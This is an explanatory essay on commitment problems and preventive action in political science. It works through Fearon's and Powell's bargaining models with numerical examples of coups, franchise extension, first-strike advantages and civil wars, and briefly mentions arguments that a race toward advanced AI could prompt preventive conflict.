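# Commitment problems and preventive action when rivals expect a shift in power

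## Why rivals fight when a bargain would leave both better off

A commitment problem arises when a bargain would leave all sides better off but fails because someone will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states, especially those in which a country that expects to grow weaker attacks while it is still strong. It also applies to struggles between factions within a country. A faction is a group that competes for control of the state, such as a party, an army command, an ethnic bloc, or a company leadership with political power. It may stage a coup or rewrite the constitution because it expects to have less power later. Preventive action is costly action that people take now because they expect their position to worsen. It is puzzling because the side about to gain would usually give up a good deal to avoid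 it.

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if both can foresee its likely result, they would do better to agree on something close to that result beforehand and save the lives and money. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) poses this puzzle and argues that the usual explanations fail to address it. One is that no authority stands above states to stop them from fighting. That explains why war is possible, but states that are free to use force still have reason to prefer a less destructive settlement. Others are that both sides expected to gain more than they would lose, or that a declining power attacked before it was too late. But a rising power does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so Fearon asks what stops it from offering concessions, now and in later years, that would make the attack pointless.

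Fearon deliberately leaves out two explanations for war, that leaders may be irrational and that they may start wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens. He thinks the second is very important in practice, but he wants to know whether war can happen even between sides that reason well and bear its full costs.

### The divisions that beat a fight

Suppose sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a state's annual budget. A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The fight would destroy 0.2 of the prize, and the winner would take the rest. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. These are the sides' guaranteed payoffs, written M, which are the amounts each can secure on average by acting alone.

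A will refuse any share below 0.48. B will refuse any share below 0.32, so A can get at most 0.68. Any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than fighting. The two minimum shares add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is the bargaining surplus, which equals what the fight would destroy.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general form of the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and d is the fraction that fighting destroys, the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d for any p. With d = 0.2, raising A's chance to 0.9 moves the range up to 0.72–0.92 without narrowing it. A strong side can therefore demand more than a weak one, but an imbalance of power does not by itself produce a fight. Fearon illustrates the range with two people who are splitting $100 and can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds.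 The fight is worth $30 to each, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off.

The result depends on disputable assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can enjoy gambling on its own survival (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception). The prize must be divisible. The example also assumes a single interaction, with A's chance of winning fixed at 0.6.

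### Private information and the inability to commit

Fearon concludes that two explanations hold up for why rivals fight when a bargain would leave both better off. One is that the sides have private information and reason to misrepresent it, and the other is that they cannot commit to keeping a bargain.

Each side knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose B has a secret plan that convinces it that its chance of winning is 0.7, while A still believes its own chance is 0.6. B now wants at least 0.56 and A at least 0.48. Those shares add up to 1.04, so no division satisfies both. Telling A about the plan would not help, because B would claim to have a plan even if it had none, and proving the claim would give the plan away. Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain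 and refused real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about the two armies, but explaining to the Russians how it meant to win would have damaged its chances.

Private information explains the start of a conflict better than its long continuation. Powell notes that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, and that after a few years each side usually knows the other's strength and resolve well. He also thinks that informational models fit 1939 badly. In those models, a side that knows exactly what its opponent will accept always prefers to concede it rather than fight. But as British leaders grew surer of what Hitler wanted after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became less willing to satisfy him. This evidence is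 only suggestive. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell calls the turn toward commitment problems a research "bet".

An inability to commit can cause war even when both sides know the odds, know what the other wants, and can see a division that beats fighting. The division has to last, and one side will later be able to demand more. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival, not because it expects to be attacked later. His example is Austria-Hungary before 1914, whose leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise moderation there to avoid an attack. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that nobody would have bothered to propose it, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason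 to push further whatever its leaders had once intended.

Fearon kept indivisible prizes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, as a third logical possibility. He doubted that they mattered much, since rivals can usually pay each other or bring in other issues. Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize, with a 0.6 chance for A and 0.4 for B. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while fighting is worth only 0.48 and 0.32, because the draw has the same odds as the war and destroys nothing. Both sides therefore prefer the draw to war, but the bargain fails because the loser can still fight. Powell compares the rivals to parties in a contract dispute, who would both save money by going to arbitration but gain nothing from it unless the ruling binds the loser. The point has some weight within countries, where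 the prize is often an office that one person holds at a time and an election settles who governs only if the loser accepts the result.

Neither explanation predicts any particular war. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Fearon had already conceded part of this point, noting that private information and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics, so they cannot on their own explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. He argued that a model built on either condition shows which quantities to look at, such as the size of a power shift and the losses from fighting.

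### Two factions and a change of fortune

Suppose an army command and a civilian party share a country's annual budget of 1, and both look ten years ahead. If they fought this year, the army would win with probability 0.6. Next year, oil fields in the party's home region will begin producing revenue that pays for a militia, and from then on the army's chance of winning will be 0.2. Both sides know this. Whoever wins a fight governs alone for the rest of the ten years, and the fight destroys a fifth of each remaining year's budget.

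If the army stages a coup this year, it has a 0.6 chance of winning control of the budget for ten years, but the fighting destroys a fifth of each year's budget. The coup is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 budgets to the army and 3.2 to the party. Both would prefer an equal split every year, which is worth 5 to each. But from next year the party's chance of winning a fight rises to 0.8, so it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of a budget a year by fighting and will not settle for 0.5. The army can foresee this, so the best offer it can believe is all of this year's budget and 0.36 of a budget a year for the next nine years, which comes to 4.24. That is less than 4.8, so the army strikes, and the country loses two full budgets even though neither side has misjudged the other.

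The party's leaders may be sincere when they offer the equal split, but they have no way to give up next year's strength this year. Fearon notes that a rising side can have reason to hand over or limit the source of its new power. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. If the party could reliably sign away part of the oil revenue, the army might have no reason to stage a coup. A smaller shift in power would also help. If the army's chance fell only to 0.5, the party could credibly offer it as much as 0.6 a year, far more than enough to keep the peace. Powell has worked out a general condition for how large the shift must be before early action is worthwhile.

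Within a country, unlike between states, courts and police can enforce most bargains. But Powell applies the argument to "weakly institutionalized states", where the government has no effective monopoly on force, so courts and police offer little assurance that a bargain will be kept. They are also a weak safeguard in better-ordered countries when the bargain concerns who will command them.

### Preventive and pre-emptive action

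A rival acts preventively when it expects its power to decline, and pre-emptively when the other side seems about to attack. Levy, in *Preventive War*, describes the logic of prevention as "better now than later" and adds that those who pre-empt do not want war but think they have no choice, while those who act preventively want to fight now because they fear a worse fight, or a worse peace, later.

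Writers constantly confuse pre-emption with prevention. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray blames officials and many analysts for the confusion, and adds that prevention, unlike pre-emption, is controversial. How to distinguish the two is also open to dispute. Most of the literature does so by whether the threat is imminent, but the philosopher Ezekiel Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, proposes using how certain the coming wrong is, even if it is some way off.

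Pre-emption also seems at first to work differently from preventive war, because it depends on a first-strike advantage, the gain in the chance of winning that comes from moving first. If the prize is again worth 1 and striking first adds 0.1 to either side's chance of winning, A can expect 0.56 from a surprise attack and B can expect 0.40. The range of divisions that keeps both at peace then shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04. If the advantage is 0.15, no such division exists. Powell treats this as another power shift, since a side that chooses to talk passes its chance to strike first to the other. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer.

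Levy reserves the term preventive war for a military response to a shift in military power. For factions the idea has to be wider, because much of what they can do early involves no battle:

- A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state. When a sitting leader does it, it is a self-coup.
- A purge removes rivals from the government or the security forces while the ruler still can. It may drive them to rebel, which is one half of the coup–civil war trap.
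- A revolt is an uprising by people who expect the government to become too strong to resist.
- Secession takes a region out of the state before the center can hold it by force.
- Entrenchment changes rules, offices or control of force so that those in power are hard to remove or their policies hard to reverse.

Entrenchment can be legal and still be wasteful. In a model by Rui de Figueiredo that Powell summarizes, a party prefers policies it can adjust as circumstances change. But if it expects to lose office soon and stay out for long, it locks in a rigid version.

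Some writers expect advanced AI to bring a larger and faster power shift than those in the historical cases. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to states on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and claims that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a lasting lead would be preventive in the sense above. A similar fear could arise within one country, among parties, ministries, army commands and the leaders of AI companies. The army command in the story knew the odds, the date on which they would change and the losses a coup would bring, while factions anticipating advanced AI would have to guess all three. It is therefore an open question whether the logic still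 holds for them if they come to think that control of advanced AI will decide who rules.

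## How large a shift in power makes early action pay

The army command in the example staged its coup because its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. If the fall had stopped at 0.5, the civilian party could have offered enough to prevent the coup. The smallest shift that makes a coup worthwhile lies between these two, and Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, works out where. He noticed that separate models of coups, secessionist wars, preventive wars and policies that a party locks in before losing office all ended in waste for the same reason, which he expressed as a single inequality.

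### What the army can secure and what the party can promise

Without the ten-year limit, the country in the army and party example has a budget of 1 every year forever. Both sides value next year's budget at a fraction δ of this year's. With δ = 0.9, next year's budget is worth 0.9 today, the one after that 0.81, and so on. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 budgets. Powell writes B for this total, which is unrelated to the side called B in earlier examples.

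The party is side 1, the rising side, and the army is side 2. The party would win a fight this year with probability p, and a fight in any later year with probability p + Δ. Whoever wins a fight takes every budget from then on, but the fight destroys a fraction d of each one.

Suppose p = 0.3 and d = 0.2. If the army strikes now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 budgets. That is its guaranteed payoff, M₂(t), where t is the present year. The party's guaranteed payoff, M₁(t), is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4. The party would rather give the army 5.6 budgets' worth than face a coup, because it would still have 4.4 left.

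The party can't credibly offer the army that much. It has only one budget to hand over this year, so the other 4.6 would have to come from later years. But from next year the party will be able to get more by fighting than it can now. If its chance of winning rises to 0.8, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 budgets from fighting, and it will not settle for less, whatever it promised while it was weak. The most it can credibly leave the army from next year is therefore 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 budgets, which are worth 3.24 today. Adding the whole of this year's budget brings the best credible offer to 4.24, which is less than the 5.6 the army needs, so the army strikes.

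In symbols, the declining side fights when

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

The left side is what it can secure now. On the right, the 1 is this year's whole budget, and the bracket is everything that will be left next year once the rising side has taken what it can then get by force. Since the whole stream equals this year's budget plus the discounted stream from next year (B = 1 + δB), the right side simplifies to B − δM₁(t+1). Subtracting M₁(t) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition:

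δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising side's power grows in a year, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. A fight is unavoidable when the growth is larger than the surplus. In the example, the growth is 0.9 × 6.4 − 2.4 = 3.36 budgets and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. Powell measures power by what a side can secure for itself, so anything that changes this amount, such as a new law or a lost election, counts as a power shift.

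The same terms may be easier to remember as a sum. The army can claim 5.6 budgets today, and the party will be able to claim 6.4 next year, worth 5.76 today. The two claims total 11.36 budgets, but there are only 10 to share.

If nothing changes from year to year, the condition never holds. The party's guaranteed payoff is then 2.4 in both years, so the left side is 0.9 × 2.4 − 2.4 = −0.24, while the surplus cannot be negative.

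Powell proves the result for a broad class of two-sided contests that he calls stochastic games, in which the sides meet repeatedly and their situation can change by chance or through their actions. If the condition holds at some point on every path that would avoid waste, every equilibrium involves waste. Bargaining may still break down for other reasons when the condition does not hold.

### Two shifts compared

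For a fight that ends the contest, both guaranteed payoffs have a simple form. The party's is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) this year and (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) next year. The two sides' payoffs this year add up to (1 − d)/(1 − δ), so the surplus is d/(1 − δ). Putting these into the condition and multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives

(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d

For very patient actors, whose δ is close to 1, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, meaning the declining side fights if fighting now rather than later gains it more than the fight destroys.

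With p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 leads to a coup and a shift of 0.3 does not:

| | Party's chance rises to 0.8 (Δ = 0.5) | Party's chance rises to 0.6 (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Army's payoff from a coup now | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| What the party can secure from next year | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Most it can credibly leave the army from then on, in today's value | 3.24 | 4.68 |
| The same plus all of this year's budget | 4.24 | 5.68 |
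| Result | Coup | Peace is possible |

The peace in the right-hand column is fragile. It is worth only 0.08 of a budget more to the army than a coup, and a shift of about 0.31 would be enough to produce a coup. It also requires the party to hand over nearly all of this year's budget. If the party could give up only half, because it has salaries to pay or supporters to keep, its best offer would be worth 5.18 to the army, and the army would strike.

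When the army is more patient, a smaller shift in power is enough to cause a coup. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the stream of budgets is worth 20 and a coup is worth 11.2 to the army. The best the party can offer after a shift of 0.3 is then 10.88, so the same shift now produces a coup. The party can hand over only this year's budget with certainty, and the more the army cares about later years, the less that payment is worth to it by comparison. In other settings, people who care about the future usually find it easier to cooperate, because they have more to lose from a quarrel.

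Even an uncertain shift can make early action pay. If the oil fields have a 60 percent chance of coming into production next year, which would raise the party's chance of winning to 0.8, and a 40 percent chance of never producing anything, the party would secure an average of 0.6 × 6.4 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 4.8 next year, the same as in the right-hand column. The army would hold back at these odds, but it would strike if it put the chance of oil above about 62 percent.

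### How much the fight destroys

For very patient actors the smallest shift that makes early action pay is d/(1 − d), and it rises quickly with the damage:

| Share of the prize that a fight destroys | Shift needed in the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |

If a fight destroys half the prize, even a shift of 1, which takes the rising side from no chance of winning to certain victory, only makes the declining side indifferent to fighting. If a fight destroys more than that, no shift is large enough to make early action worthwhile. Less destruction is enough to rule out early action when the sides are less patient or the rising side already has some chance of winning. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, a fight that destroys 37.5 percent of the budget rules out a coup, even if the party is certain to win from next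 year on. Greater damage increases the surplus that the two sides can share by staying at peace, and it reduces what the rising side can later extract by threatening a fight.

The limit of one half depends on how costs are counted. In the 2004 article, Powell also uses a version where each side bears a fixed cost regardless of who wins. Very patient sides then fight whenever the shift in power exceeds their combined costs. If those costs total half a budget a year, a shift of 0.6 is enough to cause fighting, so the limit disappears.

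How long the damage lasts also matters, because d is a share of every future budget. A coup that wipes out two years' budgets but does no lasting damage destroys a fifth of the stream of future budgets if the sides value that stream at 10 budgets. If they are patient enough to value it at 100, the coup destroys only a fiftieth, and a very small shift in power would be enough to set it off. Lasting damage, such as a split army or a ruined industry, is therefore the main deterrent for patient factions.

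Powell doubted that shifts are this large in the cases for which the theory was first developed. He suggested that when one country's economy grows faster than another's, the resulting shift in military power is too small to explain war in this way, although he admitted that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. He also pointed out that his condition takes the shifts as given and doesn't explain where they come from. He found sudden shifts easier to picture in a legislature, where one election can give a party the much greater powers of the majority and the next can take them away.

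### What Powell assumes about the two sides

In this calculation, the army and the party are each a single actor that bears all the losses from a fight and gets all the gains. But an officer corps can split over a coup, and its leaders may escape many of the losses. Powell relaxes this assumption in a short model in which a faction in power takes its country to war because victory would help it stay in office.

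The model also assumes that both sides know the current and future odds, and that each knows the other knows them. Without this shared knowledge, the army in the right-hand column of the first table might expect a shift of 0.32 when the true figure was 0.30. It would then strike unless the party could prove the true figure, which is usually difficult. Powell leaves out private information to study commitment problems on their own, but he expects many real conflicts to involve both.

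The most demanding assumption is that the winner takes everything for good. Suppose the loser of a fight keeps a fifth of whatever is left, perhaps because the winner needs the loser's administrators or fears an uprising. The gap between winning and losing is then smaller, so a given change in the odds matters less. With d = 0.2 and very patient sides, the smallest shift that produces a fight rises from 0.25 to about 0.42. If the loser keeps two fifths, no shift is large enough to produce one.

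The army may also lose power again after a coup. If it expected to govern for ten years and to get nothing after that, the coup would be worth about 3.6 budgets to it, less than the 4.24 that the party can credibly offer even when the party's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8. The army would have to expect about fourteen years in office for a coup to be worth more than that offer. A coup also has to stop the rise in the party's power that provoked it. If the oil revenue would flow to the party's region whoever governed, the army would gain much less from a coup than the formula implies.

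### When waiting hands over the first strike

A first-strike advantage counts as a power shift too, because a side that goes on talking leaves the first strike to its rival. Powell works out how large the shift is. Suppose side 1 wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the other side does. If side 2 holds back, side 1's chance of winning goes from p − f to p + f, a shift of 2f. Putting 2f in place of Δ gives the condition for very patient sides:

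2f(1 − d) > d

If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, the bargain breaks down once f is above 0.125, which lies between the two advantages compared earlier. The simple formula for patient actors is a better guide here than in the oil example, because the sides decide each day or week whether to strike, and hardly anyone discounts the future much over a week.

Here neither side has to be in long-term decline. Both have the same reason to worry, and either may act. The condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because f appears in it twice.

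### Concessions that strengthen the rival

Sometimes two sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, in the war of 1967. A state that gives up such territory will be weaker in the next round of talks and may have to give up more. One might expect it to fight rather than make the first concession.

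Fearon showed in an unpublished 1996 paper that a shift in power need not lead to war. In his model, one side makes a series of demands for territory, and its chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it already holds. As long as a small gain in territory brings only a small gain in power, the two sides never fight. Each demand is as large as it can be without making the other side worse off conceding than fighting. The other side may end up losing a great deal, but fighting is never clearly better for it.

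Small concessions do not work if power jumps. Suppose the next piece of land contains a mountain pass, and whoever holds the pass has a far better chance of winning. No small concession is possible there, because any concession includes the pass. Among factions, control of the garrison in the capital might have the same effect. An army could give up provincial commands one by one but refuse to give up the garrison, whatever it was offered.

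In Fearon's version, any jump in power is enough for war if the sides are patient. Powell traces this result to Fearon's treatment of war's costs as a fixed sum that each side loses once, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. When Powell instead lets war destroy a share d of the benefits for good, the size of the jump needed depends on who sets the terms. If the side making concessions sets them, it keeps the whole surplus from staying at peace, which cushions it against a loss of power. The jump then has to be at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as for preventive war, or 0.25 if a fight destroys a fifth of the benefits. If the side making demands sets the terms, the other side has no cushion and even a small jump can lead to war.

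### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Slow shifts in power can also be dangerous if they persist. Powell's condition doesn't cover them because it compares one year only with the next. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* extends the analysis to these shifts and to wars that come after a delay. The one change to the formula is that the army must consider what the party will be able to secure by any later year, not just the next.

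Suppose the party's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in three equal yearly steps. No single step meets Powell's condition, since the party's power grows by 0.96 of a budget in the first year, less than the surplus of 2. But in three years the party will be able to secure 6.4 budgets, worth 4.67 today. That leaves at most 5.33 for the army, whatever happens in the meantime. The army can get 5.6 by striking now, so it strikes in the first year. If the same rise took four years, up to 5.80 would remain for the army and peace would be possible.

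As actors become more patient, the speed of the shift matters less, until only its total size matters. If δ = 0.98, a rise of 0.05 a year for ten years is enough to make the army prefer a coup at the start, which is worth 28 budgets to it, compared with at most about 24 from peace. A faction that plans decades ahead could therefore act against a trend that looks harmless from year to year.

Fearon's result that gradual concessions keep the peace concerns a different kind of gradual shift, in which one side gains power only through the other's concessions. That side can slow its own rise by asking for less. The oil revenue arrives regardless of what the party demands, so the party cannot slow its rise this way unless it can find a way to give up some of its future strength.

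The declining side delays fighting when the shift is large but still some way off. Suppose oil will raise the party's chance of winning a fight from 0.3 to 0.8 all at once, six years from now. In the last year before the shift, the army will strike, because a coup is worth 5.6 to it and peace at most 4.24, as worked out above. Both sides know this today. The army has no reason to strike now, because it can share undamaged budgets for five years and fight in the sixth. If it takes 60 percent of the budget in the meantime, waiting is worth about 5.8 to the army and 3.1 to the party, compared with 5.6 and 2.4 for fighting at once.

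The party cannot prevent the coup by being generous in those years, because by the last year the army has already spent whatever it received and faces the same choice as if it had received nothing. Several years of calm, even with generous sharing, are therefore poor evidence that the rivals have solved their commitment problem.

### How a fight over shifting power can end

In Powell's calculation, a fight is a single lottery that leaves one side in charge. Most wars between states do not end that way. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) reports that 67 of the 104 wars between 1816 and 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory. If the two sides fought because neither could trust the other to keep a bargain, the theory also has to explain what changed to let them sign one while both could still fight.

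Leventoğlu and Slantchev answer with a model in which war is a series of battles. In their worked example, each side starts with resources of 30 and they dispute a prize worth 12, so 72 is at stake. In every round they can agree on any division, and then each decides whether to attack without knowing what the other will do. A battle costs each side 1 and carries an 18 percent chance that one of them collapses and loses everything. If only one side attacks, the other is caught unprepared and bears all of that risk. A settlement therefore lasts only if neither side would gain by signing it and then launching a surprise attack.

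At the start, no settlement meets this test. To give up a surprise attack, the two sides would need shares that add up to about 74.5, but there is only 72 to divide. They fight, and every battle shrinks the amount left. After twelve battles, 48 is left and the shares they need add up to just under 48, so they make peace. An equal split gives each side 24, less than the 30 a side would have kept by giving up the prize at the beginning.

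The advantage of surprise is the same in the thirteenth round as in the first, but the gain from a successful surprise has changed relative to the damage further battles would do. For this reason, Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that a large, rapid shift in power causes war only if neither side can credibly threaten to punish an attack heavily enough. From the sixth round on, a threat to fight to the end would have kept the peace if both sides had believed it. But both know that they would settle in the thirteenth round if they got that far, so neither believes the threat, and this helps prolong the war.

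In this example, each battle carries an 18 percent chance of collapse, so both sides survive all twelve only about 9 percent of the time. In the other 91 percent, the war ends as in Powell's version, with one side gone. A settlement also depends on each battle having a fixed cost. If each battle destroyed a constant share of what was left, the gain from a surprise attack and the cost of fighting would shrink together, and fighting would never bring the two sides closer to a settlement. Leventoğlu and Slantchev think their conclusions extend to other power shifts because the mechanism is the same, but they model only first-strike advantages. A coup that fails to stop the party's oil revenue would leave the original problem in place unless the fighting also ruined the oil fields.

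### When permanent deterrence costs more than a fight

Powell describes another way a commitment problem can cause war, without any shift in power. In most bargaining models, fighting is costly but preparing to fight is free. In reality, a side that wants to deter an attack has to pay for soldiers and weapons every year. It may decide that fighting to eliminate its rival would be cheaper, even at the risk of losing.

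Suppose the army and the party each spend 0.12 of a yearly budget on guarding against the other. Peace then leaves them 0.76 a year between them for other uses. A fight that destroys a fifth of each year's budget leaves 0.80, and the winner no longer has to pay for protection. The two sides' expected gains from fighting therefore add up to more than they have now, so at least one of them would do better to attack. If both sides are very patient, this happens whenever d, the share of the budget a fight destroys, is smaller than m₁ + m₂, their combined yearly arms spending. If attacking also improves a side's odds of winning, it happens at lower levels of spending.

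Powell's historical example is President Eisenhower's 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought that the United States could deter a Soviet attack by always being ready to inflict the greater loss. But he feared that the expense, if it went on indefinitely, would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war itself, at the best moment it could choose. The letter shows only that he weighed this option, which the United States never took.

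The army and the party would both be better off if they agreed to disarm, since together they would save 0.24 of a budget a year. But each would have to trust the other not to rebuild its forces in secret, and whichever disarmed first would be easier to attack.

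## How factions inside a country act before losing power

Powell's condition can hold even in a country with honest judges and an obedient army, because courts cannot enforce some promises. One of Powell's examples is that one Congress cannot bind the next. If a party promises to leave a rival's law alone but repeals it after winning an election, courts will not block the repeal, because it is legal.

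Factions inside a country can be in the same position as the army in the earlier example, which was strong for one more year and then weak. These factions include rich landowners during a recession, rebels who face a government in disarray, a small party that happens to be in office, and a ruling faction that expects to lose office. Economists and political scientists have modeled all four cases.

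### Coups during a recession

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, describe a country with a rich minority and a poor majority. In a democracy the poor set the taxes and everyone receives an equal share of the revenue, so the rich pay in more than they get back. The rich can stage a coup, which always succeeds but destroys part of everyone's income that year. Recessions occur at random, and a coup destroys less income during a recession because there is less to lose, so the rich threaten a coup only then.

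During a recession, the poor can cut taxes to zero. But they can't credibly promise to keep taxes low, because once the economy recovers, the rich will no longer find a coup worthwhile, and the poor will return to the tax rate they prefer.

Suppose the rich in a democracy earn 100 in a normal year and 50 in a recession, and lose a net tenth of their income to taxes. One year in five is a recession, and both sides value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. A coup destroys 40 percent of that year's income and puts the rich in power until the next recession, when the threat of revolution forces them to give the vote back. Holding power from next year on is therefore worth about 21.5 to them today. In a normal year, a coup would cost them 40 and gain them 31.5, including the 10 they would save in tax that year, so they put up with democracy. In a recession it would cost them only 20, so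 they stage one even if the government offers to collect no tax that year.

The government's offer falls short by about 1.5. A promise to cut next year's taxes by a quarter would more than cover the gap if the rich could believe it.

The elite could make the government's promise of low taxes believable by threatening a coup in the next recession if the government breaks its word. Acemoglu and Robinson rule out such threats by assuming that each side responds only to present conditions, not past conduct. Powell allows them and finds that promises of low taxes become easier to believe and coups easier to avoid. In the example, where the gap is small, such a threat would probably be enough. He also shows that for some values even the harshest threat fails, and those are the cases that satisfy his general condition.

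In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the survival of democracy depends on how much a coup would destroy. If it would destroy a great deal, the poor set whatever taxes they like. If it would destroy somewhat less, democracy survives because the government cuts taxes in every recession. If it would destroy less still, the country alternates between democracy and dictatorship. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and regained it in 1946, 1973 and 1983. Inequality makes such swings more likely, because a poorer majority votes for higher taxes.

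Acemoglu and Robinson cite two studies that found coups are more common in recessions. This supports the model only weakly, because recessions also discredit governments, which would make coups more likely even if nobody were thinking about future taxes. A more distinctive implication of the model is that frequent recessions should make coups less likely, other things being equal, because the rich lose less under democracy if the poor often have to cut taxes.

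Acemoglu and Robinson's clearest examples of preventive coups involve land reform and other radical reforms. Giving the poor land or schooling should protect democracy in the long run, since a more equal society has less reason to tax the rich. But the rich may expect the reform and back a coup before it is complete. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this happened in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. In Guatemala and Chile, the new rulers returned land to landowners who had backed the coup. Armies may have a similar motive. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) argue that a strong army threatens a new democracy until the government reforms it.

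### Extending the vote to avoid a revolution

Sometimes the majority is the side with a brief advantage. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) models a country where a rich elite governs and the poor can overthrow it, but only in years when they are organized enough to try. A revolution destroys part of the country's wealth, so both sides would prefer that the elite share some of its income. The elite can do so while the threat lasts, but it can't credibly promise to continue once the threat has passed. It may therefore have to give the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes in later years.

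Suppose average income is 100 and a poor person earns 50. A tax of 40 percent, shared out equally, would raise the poor person's income to 70, and a revolution would raise it to 60 a year. If the elite keeps power and imposes the full tax only in years of threat, a poor person who values income next year at 0.9 times income this year can expect the equivalent of 52 + 18q a year, where q is the chance of a threat in any later year. This comes to 62.8 if q is 0.6, so the poor will accept the transfers, but only 55.6 if q is 0.2, so transfers alone won't prevent a revolution.

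When the poor majority often threatens to revolt, the elite may give it money but not the vote, because both sides know the elite will soon have to pay again. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France, which had weaker labor movements, did extend it.

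The model's sharp dividing line, q = 0.44 in the example, should be treated with some caution. In the original result, if q is below the line, the elite always extends the vote as soon as a threat appears. But if the poor expect to get the vote in the next crisis, they may accept a transfer in this one, and the elite is then tempted to wait. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected their result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. In the example, the elite still can't rely on transfers forever when q is below the line.

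The historical evidence is best for Britain. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Years of riots preceded the reform, and more riots preceded the extension of the vote in 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge other explanations, including changes in the elite's values and competition between its factions for new voters. Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) questions theories in which elites give up power on purpose. Later work by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues also weakens the assumption that democracy reliably moves money from rich to poor, concluding that its effects on inequality are ambiguous. The rich might still stage a coup because they expect redistribution, but they would sometimes be wrong.

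Granting the vote also works as a promise only if the elite can't easily take it back. The 2000 model assumes this. But France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

### Rebels who fight while the government is weak

Rebels against a central government often have only a short period in which fighting might succeed. In Fearon's *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004), that period begins when the state temporarily loses strength or legitimacy. The government would like to end the threat by giving the rebels control of their region, but once it recovers it will have reason to take that control back.

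Suppose a government and a rebel group dispute a region that yields 1 a year. In nine years out of ten the government is strong and the rebels can do nothing. In the other year the government is weak and the rebels can start a war. Each year of war leaves the government 0.5 and the rebels 0.2 and destroys the remaining 0.3. Each year of war also has a 10 percent chance of ending in a government victory, a 10 percent chance of ending in secession and an 80 percent chance of ending in stalemate, in which case the war goes on. Both sides value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so the region is worth 10 in total.

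In a year when the government is weak, the rebels can secure 4.73 by fighting. From the next year, the government can secure 6.83 by offering nothing and fighting when it has to, which is worth 6.15 today. It can therefore credibly leave the rebels at most 10 − 6.15 = 3.85. This is less than the 4.73 they can get by fighting, so they fight, even though war reduces the two sides' combined total from 10 to about 8.7.

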